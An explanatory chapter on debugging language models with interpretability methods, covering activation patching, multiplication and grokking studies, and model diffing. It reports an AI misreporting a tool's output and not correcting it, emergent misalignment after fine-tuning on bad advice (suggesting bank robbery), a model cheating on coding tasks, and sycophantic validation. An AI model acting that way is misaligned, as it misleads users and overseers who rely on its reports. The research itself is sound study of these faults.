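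Anthropic used such a graph on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. Automated tests had found that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes misreported it, usually by giving the expected result. In one test, the model used a tool on a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. The researchers had arranged for the tool to return 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

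An early look at the active features showed that some were related to bugs and deception. This raised the possibility that the model was misreporting the result to deceive the user.

The attribution graph suggested a less worrying cause. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active at that point. When the model wrote its report, it attended partly to the tool's result, where an "ends in 92" feature favoured 492. It attended more strongly to its earlier calculation, so it reported 491. On this account, the model mixed up two sources of the number and had no plan to mislead anyone.

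After the model had written 491, however, features for deception and mistakes did become active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. For the token after 491, its description included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

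Activity that starts after the number cannot have caused it, so these signs are compatible with the benign explanation of the error. But they suggest the model detected that its report was false and did not correct it. Anthropic interprets the evidence in much the same way, and found no sign of the behaviour spreading to other kinds of deception.

The links in the graph are estimates, and they come from a single conversation. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature at the question and see whether the model then reports 492. Anthropic did not describe such a test. Still, given the graph, an engineer would first try training on examples where a tool returns an unexpected result and the model reports it accurately, because they address this fault more directly than general training against lying.

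### When a feature only accompanies the failure

The suspicion of deception came from features that were active during an error. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested how much such evidence can show. They gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word here is "Mary", and the model completed 79.7% of the sentences correctly.

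They then compared how active each of 24,576 SAE latents was in the 61 failures and the 239 successes. The latent that differed most was on average 56 times as active in the failures, and its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object that changed hands was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. An obvious explanation was that the model represented the keys as encryption keys, which disrupted its choice of name.

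An ablation did not support this explanation. With the latent removed at every token, the model got 2 of the 45 sentences right, down from 3. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sentences with other random seeds, the latent ranked first in only one of five sets. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the top 100 latents, with AUCs of 0.929 and 0.927.

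The correlation showed which sentences fail. In all five sets, the model failed on at least 75% of the sentences with "the keys", a pattern that would have been easy to miss in an average score. But the correlation could not show which computation goes wrong. The ablation doesn't show this either, because it covered only one latent at one layer. Several latents together or an earlier layer could still be responsible.

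An engineer would do well to read the wrong answers first. The scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so the model may have failed without choosing the wrong person. Patching would be a natural step after that, because the sentences differ by only one word. The engineer could copy activations from a sentence with "the ball" into the same sentence with "the keys", layer by layer, and see where the right name returns.

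### Facts that do not combine

Questions that join two facts have been a good test of these methods, because a model can recall each fact separately and still get the combined question wrong. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two facts, but his name isn't in the prompt.

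In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They copied the activation at "Imagine" into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe what the activation represented. A description named the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly when the activation came from an early layer. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt.

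This suggested that some failures happen because the model identifies Lennon too late. If early layers store the facts about Lennon's marriage, the model can't use them once the computation has passed those layers. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in two of the six models, the bridge became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

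To test the idea, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. This back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the models' wrong answers. But they counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The result shows that the models had the facts they needed and that extra processing could often combine them, but it is weaker evidence that lateness was the usual cause of the errors.

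Longer chains don't fit the idea well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reading method to questions with up to four steps. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at its own token, at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal in two-step questions. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the order stayed the same after filtering. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects the relevant ones. If so, a model can fail because it recalls too little or because it selects the wrong facts.

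Other studies suggest that the problem is the form of the bridge rather than its timing. In *Imagine*-style questions, the network may represent the bridge differently as the output of the first step than as the input to the second. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) used patching to show that the bridge failed to link the two steps for new combinations of facts, and addressed this by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) followed models through training, replacing the bridge's activation at layer 5 with one for the same entity from another context. As these swaps became more successful, the models got better at combining facts.

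*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the most complete diagnosis. Shi fine-tuned models on invented changes to facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could almost always state the new fact. But when they had to use it as an intermediate step, such as to name the head of state of the person's country, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 30% of the time.

Shi found that fine-tuning had not brought the model's activation for the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" any closer to its activation for the new country. Shi then replaced the phrase's activation, in the middle layers, with the one the original model computes for the new country in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the fine-tuning method. Inserting the activation for the old country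 or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain depended on inserting the right country rather than just changing the activation.

The second fact and the ability to use it were therefore intact, and the fault was in how fine-tuning had stored the first. Shi added a term to the training loss to correct this:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation for the phrase and e is the original model's activation for the new country. A further term kept other people's countries unchanged. With both terms, accuracy on the original questions rose from 30% to 71%, above the 54% the model achieved on facts it already knew. When Shi patched the old country's activation back into models trained this way, accuracy dropped sharply, which confirmed that the training had worked by replacing that activation.

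### Backup components

An ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy the right name to the end of sentences like the one about John and Mary. When researchers ablate one of these heads, other heads that normally contribute little partly compensate for it.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components replace about 70% of the contribution lost when a component is ablated. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, ablating it may lower the difference by only 0.6. The effect is usually still detectable, but the head can fall far down a ranking of components by ablation effect. Engineers can ablate suspected backups together with the main head, or measure the head's direct contribution to the logits before other components compensate.

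Some components consistently push the output away from the right answer, so ablating one improves the score. If an engineer's explanation leaves out these components along with some of the helpful ones, the errors can cancel, and the explanation may seem to account for the whole behaviour when it covers only half of it.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A patched run mixes parts of two computations, so it may put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such states are common across a wide range of intervention methods. They are sometimes harmless, but they may also activate a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs and change the answer for a reason unrelated to the fault.

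*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that one group showed patching can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, while another disputed that such cases are common. It also notes that patching estimates become less clean as the copied activation gets further from the one it replaces. Engineers can reduce the risk by choosing prompts that differ as little as possible.

They can also check how unusual a patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, measures its distance from normal activations:

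D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The library flags values of D above 2 by default, and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if it also moves the score by at least a tenth of the original difference. D grows with the number of entries and is typically about 64 for normal activations with 4,096 entries, so an engineer should calculate it for ordinary runs before choosing a threshold.

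### The choice of contrast

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If an engineer compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment can locate where the model represents the politician. It won't find the components that detect a question about a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, therefore used two contrasts, one that changed the letter of the correct option and one that changed its content.

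*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about the same model could change depending on the measure used and how the prompt was corrupted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that both results hold on new prompts.

Even that may not help if the contrast is badly chosen. In the locker experiment, the clean prompt listed Ben last, so a model that always copies the last number would answer 47 by luck. Patching would then carry "the last number is 47" into the corrupted run and restore the right answer with an effect of 0.75, although no component in either run had identified Ben's locker. To avoid this, the engineer could choose clean prompts that the model gets right with Ben in the middle. If there are none, the engineer could take the activations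 from an earlier checkpoint that answers correctly, much as Shi copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one.

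## When a model never learns the task: the case of multiplication

Patching needs a run that ends in the right answer. If neither the finished model nor any earlier checkpoint learned the task, there are hardly any such runs. The engineer can then train a second model by a method that works and compare the two networks.

In October 2025, a team that included University of Chicago researchers published a diagnosis of why small transformers fail to multiply two four-digit numbers unless they write out the steps. The university's article *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes the work.

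### Two models of the same size

The Chicago team trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads from scratch on 80,800 problems. In the standard run, each example contained only the question and the answer, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. After 13 epochs (passes through the data), the model got about 1% of answers entirely right, even on the problems it had trained on. It was no better after 60 epochs, and a model with 12 layers and eight heads also stalled at about 1%.

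The small model got about 81% of individual digits right. If errors had been independent and equally likely at all eight digits, about 19% of answers (0.81⁸) would have been entirely right. The actual figure was much lower, which means that the errors clustered in certain positions. The loss for each digit showed that the model soon learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, but never the middle ones.

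The second model was the same size and trained on the same problems, but its examples at first included the intermediate steps of long multiplication between the question and the answer. Each epoch removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer remained. This model got every test problem right. By the end it received the same input as the failing model and answered just as directly, so the difference in accuracy had to come from what the two networks computed internally.

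The method of gradually removing steps comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), which used it to train GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. Trained without any steps, the same model reached 29% on four-digit numbers and 1% on five-digit ones. The 29% is well above the Chicago team's 1%, perhaps because GPT-2 Small was already pretrained and saw ten times as many problems. Deng and colleagues also list MathGLM-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, which reached 95% on four-digit numbers without steps. Standard training can therefore succeed with a different model and more data, although a deeper network alone did not help the Chicago team.

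### What each digit of a product needs

Long multiplication of 47 × 38 shows why the middle digits are hard:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 4×8 + 7×3 = 53 | 5 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×3 = 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1,786. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, the rule for column k is

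s_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + carry_k

digit_k = s_k mod 10

carry_{k+1} = ⌊s_k / 10⌋

The hundreds digit has only one product of its own, 4×3, but the carry into it depends on the other three products. With four-digit numbers, the thousands column adds up four products and receives a carry that depends on six more. The outer digits are easier because the units digit needs a single product, and the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine the first digit of the answer.

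The running sum s_k combines everything needed to compute digit k, so a model that has s_k at the right token only has to output the last digit of s_k.

### Inside the working model and the failing one

In the working model, first-layer attention heads attended to pairs of digits and stored information about each partial product at the current token. When the model reached a later answer digit, second-layer heads attended to the earlier tokens that held the products it needed. For the tens digit of 47 × 38, they would retrieve 4×8 and 7×3. These links form a small tree, with the answer digit at the top and pairs of input digits at the bottom.

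Linear probes recovered the running sum from this model's activations. Attribution showed that its output digits depended on the distant input digits that long multiplication requires. The model represented the digits 0 to 9 with a few periodic waves. When a head attended to two digits, it added their representations, which gave each pair its own position in activation space.

The failing model had neither these long-range links nor the regular representation of digits. The Chicago team concluded that it had reached a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. It had learned the digits that need little information from elsewhere, but the gradients for the middle digits never produced the right connections.

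A comparison like this can only suggest possible causes, because two networks that differ in accuracy will also differ in many other ways. The wave-like digits might be essential to success or might only accompany it. The running sum was the most promising candidate because the arithmetic requires it.

A model that writes out its steps can fail at the same point. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a tiny transformer multiplying 983 × 43 listed the right six partial products, from 36,000 down to 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The training format required it to sum as many as nine numbers in one step, with no intermediate totals.

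### Training the model to track the running sum

The Chicago team tested the diagnosis by adding the missing quantity to the training target. They attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained each readout to predict the running sum at every answer digit:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted s_k − s_k)²

The extra term rewards the heads for gathering the right products and carries even when the model gets the digit wrong. With it, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first, as the failing model had, but then continued inwards until it had learned them all.

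This is strong evidence that the obstacle was the training signal. The architecture and the order of the digits were the same as before, so a two-layer transformer already had enough capacity. The new model built a similar tree in its first layer, but one of its heads also attended to all the necessary digits at once, so the result doesn't show that the model needs the exact mechanism found earlier.

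The fix depends on knowing which intermediate quantity is missing. That is easy for multiplication, because the algorithm is centuries old, and much harder for a task such as judging legal arguments. The Chicago team describe their extra loss as specific to multiplication and leave a general version to future work.

### Changing the layout instead

Wei (2026) rejects this diagnosis in a reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Wei points out that a child doing long multiplication handles only neighbouring digits and a carry. The long-range links come from writing the digits in a row and requiring a network to answer in a fixed number of layers. Wei calls such a difficulty a mirage if changing the layout and architecture removes it and gives a simpler rule that works on more cases.

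Wei's alternative places binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds a_i × b_j. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up. Whenever a cell in that column reaches 2, it passes a carry to the next row. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four 1s. The first column collects 1, 2 and 1, and carrying turns these into 1001, which is 9.

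A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then got every tested product right, including products of 4,096-bit numbers. The Chicago team's result covers only four-digit numbers, so Wei has much better evidence of a general procedure.

However, the network had an easier job than the Chicago models. The grid already contains every partial product, and training provided the correct next state after every step. The network had to learn how to shift and carry, whereas the Chicago models had to work out on their own how to combine the digits. The experiment also covers only binary numbers, and decimal carries are more complicated.

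The layout was not enough by itself either. Wei trained five other architectures on the same grid, including a transformer with 6,625 weights. All of them learned to predict single steps perfectly, but they made errors when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei therefore treats layout and architecture as one choice.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained an ordinary six-layer transformer with 4.8 million weights on a million four-digit problems, with no written steps. The model got 1% of answers right when the digits were directly next to each other, but 78%, 80% and 89% in three runs with a space between digits.

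They suggest that each space gives the model a free position to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the activation at each digit has to both represent that digit and predict the next one. Patching supports this. They replaced the activation at the space before the thousands digit with one from a problem with a different carry. When they did this after the fifth of six blocks, the model produced the digit implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. The patched problems had matching column sums, so the test doesn't show whether the space held only the carry or the whole running sum.

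The spaces also give the model extra positions to compute in, which may be the real reason they help. The comparison includes only one run without spaces, though that run lasted 200,000 steps and its predictions of the middle digits never improved.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a long-range dependency. On Wei's grid, the units digits can still affect the leading digit of the product, but the carry travels one row at a time over many steps. Wei does not count this as long-range. A two-layer transformer has no such sequence of steps, so it has to bring distant digits together through attention.

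The Chicago account explains why a particular model stalled and what it lacked, but offers little evidence about whether multiplication is hard in general. Wei's account explains why the difficulty changes with the layout, and why a model that learns the local rule can handle numbers of any length. But it can't explain why the Chicago model succeeded with its layout unchanged. Wei is right that multiplication can be done without long-range attention, but wrong to conclude that the diagnosis of the failing transformer was mistaken.

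The same failure can be fixed in at least three ways: adding an extra training target, gradually removing steps or, in a somewhat larger model, putting spaces between the digits. An engineer who gets one of these to work has found a sufficient change, but other changes may work too.

### A stall that ended with more training

Some models stall for a long time and then learn the task with no change to the training setup. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 30 = 17.

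They trained the model on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Looking inside the finished model, they found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of waves:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k takes only five values, the frequencies of the waves, and α_k is the weight of the wave with frequency k. The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

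This gave Nanda and colleagues two measures they could apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and it shows how well the angle method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. A model that has memorised its examples hardly depends on the five frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low. Excluded loss rises as the model comes to rely on the angle method.

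The model memorised the training data until about epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The general method was forming during this period, although test accuracy did not yet reflect it. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution and the test loss dropped suddenly.

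Longer training would not have been enough without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, because the model never generalised without it. With enough training data, there was no delay. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) measured the effect of weight decay on a similar task. With weight decay below about 0.016, few runs generalised in the time available. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 shortened the wait from 1,090 epochs to 83, but at 10 the attention heads all became identical and training failed.

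### Measuring progress before the solution is known

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier points in training. Nanda and colleagues needed to examine the trained model to find the five frequencies, and their measures could not predict when test accuracy would rise. An engineer watching a first run needs a measure that does not require knowing the finished mechanism.

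One way to judge whether a stall will end is to measure whether attention is moving to the right tokens. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. While the loss was flat, the model could copy the first number but mostly repeated itself after that. The share of attention on the relevant tokens was already rising. Multiplying the attention on those tokens by 10 shortened the plateau, and reducing that attention lengthened it, so attention was a cause of the delay. A partial solution is a poor guide to whether a stall will end, because the failing multiplication model also had one.

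Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a measure that needs no knowledge of the task. It trains a copy of the model on batch A and then batch B, trains another copy in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ × ‖η g_B‖)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. D is zero if the order makes no difference. In experiments on translating commands into actions and on tracking nested brackets, D rose sharply before generalisation in 26 of the 27 runs that generalised.

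An early signal is of little use if it also appears in runs that will never succeed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next before. A head that attends to the previous token normally forms first. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, this head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training time needed to learn induction, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on training loss.

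Howe then trained models on data that made induction impossible to learn. In one artificial language, attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs with that language. There were no false alarms when Howe also required an early improvement in copying. Howe studied only tiny models and one well-understood skill, but testing a warning signal on runs that cannot succeed would also suit larger models.

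Other claims about early signals have not held up. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, a 2026 revision, concerns a wave-like pattern that appears before grokking. The author withdraws an earlier claim that the pattern causes grokking, because the experiment changed weight decay rather than the pattern itself. The pattern also predicts the timing of grokking poorly.

Delayed generalisation may also occur in language models. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, compared grammar examples whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of pretraining text with examples whose key phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the model improved on the unseen phrases only after a delay.

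### When to keep training and when to change the recipe

The length of a plateau alone is weak evidence that training has failed. The failing multiplication model made no progress between epochs 13 and 60, but the modular addition model spent about 8,000 epochs with flat test accuracy before it succeeded.

Training accuracy is more informative. The addition model had already solved its training examples but still had to find a general method. In that situation, checking weight decay and the amount of data makes sense before waiting any longer. The multiplication model got only 1% of its training problems right, so it had not even memorised them, and stronger weight decay would probably not have helped.

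When training accuracy itself is stuck, the engineer should split the loss by position or type of example to find the part that isn't improving. The engineer can then run a probe on a series of checkpoints for a quantity that part needs, such as the running sum. If the probe's score is rising, more training is reasonable. If the score stays flat after the model has learned the easy parts, there is good reason to change the training method, though a poorly chosen probe could miss real progress.

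Success can also be temporary. In Verma's longest runs, 4 of 20 models that had learned the task lost their accuracy by epoch 20,000. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that internal measurements can keep changing long after test accuracy has risen. One measure of how many directions a network uses was three to five times as high when accuracy rose as it was at the end. Engineers should therefore keep testing after accuracy rises, save checkpoints, and wait for internal measurements to settle before comparing runs.

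If the training recipe has to change, a new layout, such as spaces between digits, is the easiest to try because it needs no new labels. Gradually removing steps requires worked solutions, and adding an extra loss requires the engineer to know the missing quantity and calculate it for every example. All three are quick to try on a small model first, and a small model can probably reproduce the fault, since the 2-layer and 12-layer versions failed on the same digits in multiplication.

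## Comparing a model before and after faulty fine-tuning

The multiplication model had no working version to recover. More often, a model works until a particular training step and misbehaves afterwards, so the engineer has a good checkpoint and a bad one. In model diffing, researchers compare the internals of the two checkpoints to find out what the step changed.

### The procedure

Suppose that the locker model answers 47 after SFT but 31 after DPO. The engineer runs both checkpoints on the same few hundred locker prompts and passes the activations through the same sparse autoencoder. For each latent i, the change is

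change_i = (average of z_i after DPO) − (average of z_i before DPO)

The engineer sorts the latents by this number and reads the texts that activate the top ones most strongly. If a latent for "last number in the list" has risen from 0.5 to 3.0 and hardly any others have changed, it is the most likely cause.

The next step is to test the suspected feature by steering both checkpoints. If the feature causes the fault, subtracting its direction from the faulty checkpoint's activations should make that checkpoint output 47 again, and adding the direction to the good checkpoint's activations should make it output 31. This test matters more than the ranking, because fine-tuning also changes many features unrelated to the fault.

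The engineer should run both checkpoints on the same text. If each generates its own answers, a feature's activation may rise only because the answers differ. The autoencoder also has to fit both models, so the engineer should check that it reconstructs their activations about equally well.

### Bad advice that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This result, which they called emergent misalignment, led to the best-known use of model diffing.

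In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice had the same effect. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. A second model then judged how many of the fine-tuned models' answers to 44 other prompts showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every dataset of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for a person checking the data to notice.

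OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares GPT-4o's answers before and after fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model suggested freelance work first. The fine-tuned model's first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that fine-tuning did not cause the misalignment by weakening safety training. To test whether the model had instead picked up a malicious tone from the example answers, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. o3-mini received only a score, with no examples to imitate, and still became misaligned. This suggests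 that training had strengthened something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy persona".

### The persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a 2.1-million-latent autoencoder trained on the middle layer of the base model. They ranked the latents by their average rise in activation across nine misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

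The most powerful of these latents ranked only tenth by change. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so OpenAI named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. OpenAI reports that subtracting it from the fine-tuned models almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal advice. The legal-advice model's misalignment must therefore have had other causes too.

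Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for satire increased factual errors. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, and the model learns to imitate them. When the training examples consist of bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice lowers the loss. This also strengthens the character's other habits, so training on bad advice about car repairs can lead the model to suggest robbing a bank. The steering results support this account but do not show in detail how the latents interact to produce each kind of answer.

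The toxic persona latent may also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation had risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

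In these tests, the researchers already knew which latent to watch. To see whether they could have found it without knowing the fault, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone reading those 100 might well have noticed them, but the researchers would still have needed a particular behaviour to measure in the steering test.

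### Features that weakened

A ranking by change also shows which features have weakened. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents that weakened most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of the useful ones related to answering questions or giving advice.

The latent whose activation fell most was active on clear explanatory writing, especially at the start of every assistant reply. Adding its direction back reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. The other latents that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent, so this latent gave the best correction, and a search only for latents whose activation rose would have missed it.

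Many of the weakened features that restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. OpenAI therefore interprets these features as protective and the toxic persona as a driver of misalignment.

### How little retraining restored the model

Steering helps with diagnosis, but an engineer will usually want to correct the weights. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, and about 120 examples, in batches of four, removed essentially all of the measured misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though the advice was unrelated to code.

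The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health data had mainly stopped the fault from spreading to other topics. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. An engineer should therefore test for the original fault separately, and retraining on correct examples from the same area is the safer choice.

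### When the largest change is not the cause

Fine-tuning on bad car advice will probably strengthen features for engines, brakes and numbered instructions. These features may have nothing to do with robbing banks, but any of them could rank above the real cause. If the cause falls outside the top 1,000, the researcher never steers it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid this problem by examining only the faulty model. They choose prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and collect a good and a bad answer to each. They then estimate how much each latent contributed to each answer, using the gradient method described earlier, and compare the two:

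Δ_i = average over pairs of (attribution_i to the bad answer − attribution_i to the good answer)

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical, but a latent can contribute more to one answer than to the other. In an invented example, a latent for aggressive language has an attribution of 0.6 to the bad answer and −0.2 to the good one, so the difference, Δ, is 0.8. Equal contributions cancel out, so a latent for questions about money that contributes 0.4 to both answers has a Δ of zero.

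The first case study used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and 35 pairs of answers. The second used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and 148 pairs. In both, Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 latents with the largest Δ, steered the model with them, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one.

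In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, which changes more features unrelated to the fault.

The same latent had the largest Δ in both case studies. It was most active on long, emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text, so the researchers called it "provocative". Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. It is surprising that one latent increased both, because flattering a user's mistaken beliefs and recommending violence seem like separate faults.

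These figures measure the effect of amplifying the latent. To find out how much of the original fault it explains, an engineer would suppress it in the faulty model and measure the improvement.

The method needs both good and bad answers to the same prompts. If the locker model always answers 31, the engineer has no pairs to compare and has to go back to comparing checkpoints.

### False differences from crosscoders

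Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o was a fairly easy case. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, and the misbehaviour was already known and easy to reproduce. After longer training, an autoencoder made for the original model may have no feature for a concept the new model has learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a crosscoder.

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent has one strength, z, but two directions, one for each model. If its direction in the base model has almost no length, the concept seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The original loss, with A for the base model and B for the fine-tuned one, is

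‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ_j z_j (‖d_j,A‖ + ‖d_j,B‖)

The last term keeps the dictionary sparse, but it can also produce false differences between the models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison between a base model and its chat version. The crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most were not.

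The paper identifies two causes. In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's weak contribution to one model. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's. Representing the smaller contribution would reduce the squared error by 0.15² = 0.0225 but add 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the penalty. The crosscoder therefore leaves out the base model's contribution, and the feature looks new in the chat model.

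In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. The penalty doesn't prevent this. It is 2λ for one shared latent with a strength of 1 and two directions of length 1, and also 2λ for two separate latents that each have a strength of 1 and one direction of length 1. The paper found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

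The proposed fix, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the average number of active latents per token. A shared latent counts once toward this limit, while two separate latents would count twice, and a weak contribution uses up no more of the limit. With this change, the crosscoder found far fewer chat-only latents, but most of them were genuine.

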